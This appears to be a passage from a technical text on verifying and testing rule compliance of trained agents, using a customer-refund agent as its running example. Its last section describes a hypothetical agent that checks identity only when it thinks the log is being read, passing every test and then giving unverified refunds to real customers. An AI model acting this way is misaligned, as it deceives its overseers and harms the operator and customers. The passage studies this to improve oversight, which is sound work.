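The tests took place on a grid with bombs and goals, and used two kinds of transformer. The table gives the share of episodes that satisfied each rule, averaged over three runs, without the rule in the loss and with the best α:

| Model | G ¬bomb: without | G ¬bomb: with | G ¬bomb ∧ F goal: without | G ¬bomb ∧ F goal: with |
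|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 35.3% | 49.9% | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The Decision Transformer's behaviour changed abruptly as α increased. With α up to 0.4, it hit a bomb every time. At 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it did both. Ansarifard and colleagues don't know why the Trajectory Transformer gained so much less. The same loss could in principle train any model that generates tokens one at a time, including an agent that writes tool calls, but results from a single small grid are weak evidence that it would work for such an agent.

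### Why a high average is not a guarantee

In one of the tasks from Manganaris and colleagues, the simplest robot had to avoid an area until it reached its first goal and then go on to a second. Average success over the five training runs was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points. These figures are possible only if three of the trained policies succeeded in every test episode and the other two failed in every one. An operator who deploys a single policy from such a method could get either kind, so the 60% average is a poor estimate of how often that policy will succeed.

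An average over episodes can mislead in the same way. If 99% of customers are ordinary and the agent obeys the rules with all of them, its compliance rate is at least 99%, even if it gives an unverified refund to every fraudster. Bacchiani's audit found the related problem that policies with the same reward satisfied a rule in different ways.

Even a low violation rate makes a violation likely over many episodes. An agent that complies in 99.5% of episodes has a 99.3% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 episodes. Training can't reduce the rate to exactly zero under ordinary sampling, because every token, and so every forbidden call, has a positive probability. The operator can set the sampler to discard unlikely tokens, but this prevents a forbidden call only if the call always needs a token that gets discarded.

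### Proving what a neural network will do

A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of bad outputs. It searches for an input that meets the condition and produces a bad output. If it proves that none exists, the network behaves correctly on every input that meets the condition. The problem is NP-complete. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so n units can give up to 2ⁿ combinations of these two behaviors, although a good verifier rules out most of them without examining each one.

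A query of this kind covers one decision. To check k steps, the designer chains k copies of the network with k copies of the environment model and the automaton, then asks whether any starting situation and any permitted replies lead to a violation within k steps. If episodes have at most H steps, a proof for k = H covers every episode, which is another advantage of finite horizons. But each added copy makes the query harder to answer. Six copies of a tiny network with 50 units have 300 units and up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

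If the designer has already computed the table for a step-budget filter, another method takes less computation and needs only one copy of the network. For each automaton state and each number of steps left, the verifier looks for an input on which the policy would choose a call that the filter would block. If it finds none, the filter would never intervene, so the filter's theorem applies to the policy without the filter. With six unviolated states and a budget of six calls, this takes at most 36 queries. The method can reject a compliant policy, because the verifier may find an input that never occurs in a real episode.

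Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that testing can miss unsafe behavior. They trained more than 250 agents to reach a target without hitting obstacles and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs on which each would choose an unsafe action. In later runs without a filter, the five had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are rates per trial, such an agent would have a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the collision-free trials were weak evidence of safety.

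Corsi and colleagues then used the verifier to decide where a filter was necessary. They divided the possible inputs into regions, used sampling to find those that seemed safe, and had the verifier prove or reject each one. The filter ran only in the remaining regions. Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. The filter was then active 29% to 45% of the time, and the agents still had the full guarantee. It made each episode 13 to 22 times slower, down from 31 to 40 times when it ran at every step. In a second task, with a robot in an unknown arena, the filter was active between 1.3% and 62% of the time, but there the team relied on sampling instead of exact proofs.

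A designer can also use the environment model alone to find where an agent needs a filter. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compute each action's risk of leading to a violation within h steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A state is *safe* if every action keeps this risk below a chosen threshold, *critical* if only some actions do, *dangerous* if none does, and *unsafe* if the violation has already happened.

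Suppose the violation is the refund agent's failure to finish in time, each check succeeds with probability 0.9, and the risk threshold is 2%. With four calls left and no successful check so far, the state is critical, because checking now carries a 1% risk and looking up an order carries a 10% risk. With three calls left, the state is dangerous, because even an immediate check carries a 10% risk. The filter can stay off in safe states whatever the policy is. The method of Corsi and colleagues can also switch it off in critical states if the policy provably chooses well there.

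None of this yet works for an agent built on a large language model. These models have billions of parameters, and nobody has a usable formula for "all conversations in which no identity check has succeeded". Corsi and colleagues also note that their verifier supports only some kinds of network and that the designer needs to know how the environment behaves. An operator who runs a language-model agent without a filter can therefore only test it.

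### Counting violations

Finite episodes are easy to test because a completed episode either satisfies the LTLf formula or doesn't. The tools for scoring recorded traces can therefore count violations automatically. By contrast, no finite test can show whether a service that runs forever will eventually confirm every refund.

Let v be the probability that an episode violates the formula, and suppose the test episodes are independent and come from the same distribution as the real ones. The chance that n episodes are all clean is (1 − v)ⁿ. If n episodes are in fact clean, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that

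v ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 300 this gives 0.99%. A violation rate of 1% still means ten expected violations in 1,000 episodes, and an agent that handles 10,000 customers a day could break the rules with 100 of them. Lower limits take many more clean episodes:

| Violation rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean episodes needed | Expected violations per 1,000 episodes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
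| 1% | 299 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 0.001 |

The designer needs about 58,400 clean episodes to be 95% confident that the next 1,000 episodes have at most a 5% chance of containing a violation. By the same formula, the robot arm's 16 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 17%.

If the test does find violations, the designer may want to estimate their rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured rate v̂ from n independent episodes satisfies

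P(|v̂ − v| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Estimating the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence therefore requires ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,445 episodes. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires more than 1.8 million. These counts are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible v. If the designer already knew that the rate was close to 1%, roughly 380 episodes would give the same one-point margin.

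Choosing among several agents can invalidate the calculation. Suppose a designer trains 250 agents that each violate the rules in 1% of episodes, and tests each one on 300 episodes. About 12 will show no violations by luck, and the designer will probably pick one of those. The chosen agent needs a fresh test, and so does any agent the designer repairs after a failure, because the repaired policy is new and untested.

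### When tests don't represent real use

The arithmetic is valid only for episodes that resemble the tested ones. The unfiltered Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the retail rules in 7.0% of ordinary tasks and 76.5% of adversarial ones. If 1% of customers are hostile, these figures imply an overall violation rate of 7.7%. If the share of hostile customers rises to 20%, the rate becomes 20.9%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A larger test with the old mix of customers would have estimated the 7.7% more precisely, but not the new rate.

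If a fraction η of real episodes is unlike anything in the test, and the rest follow the tested distribution with a violation rate of at most v, the real violation rate is at most (1 − η)v + η. With v = 1% and η = 5%, that is about 6%. A value for η is hard to justify, because customers who discover a weakness will use it again and tell others.

An agent that behaves differently under test is the extreme case, with η = 1. If the earlier policy, which checks identity unless it concludes that nobody is reading the log, can recognize the test, it may pass a million test episodes and then issue unverified refunds to every real customer. The test result correctly describes only how the agent behaves when it detects a test. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that more episodes of the same kind can't reveal the difference.

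One remedy is for the software to record every real episode and score a random sample afterwards, instead of running a separate test. The agent then has no test to recognize, and the sample comes from the right distribution. The same formulas apply to the sampled period, but not to the following month if the customers, the tools or the model have changed. This method finds a violation only after a real customer has received the refund, so the operator should start with small refunds and allow larger ones as the record grows.
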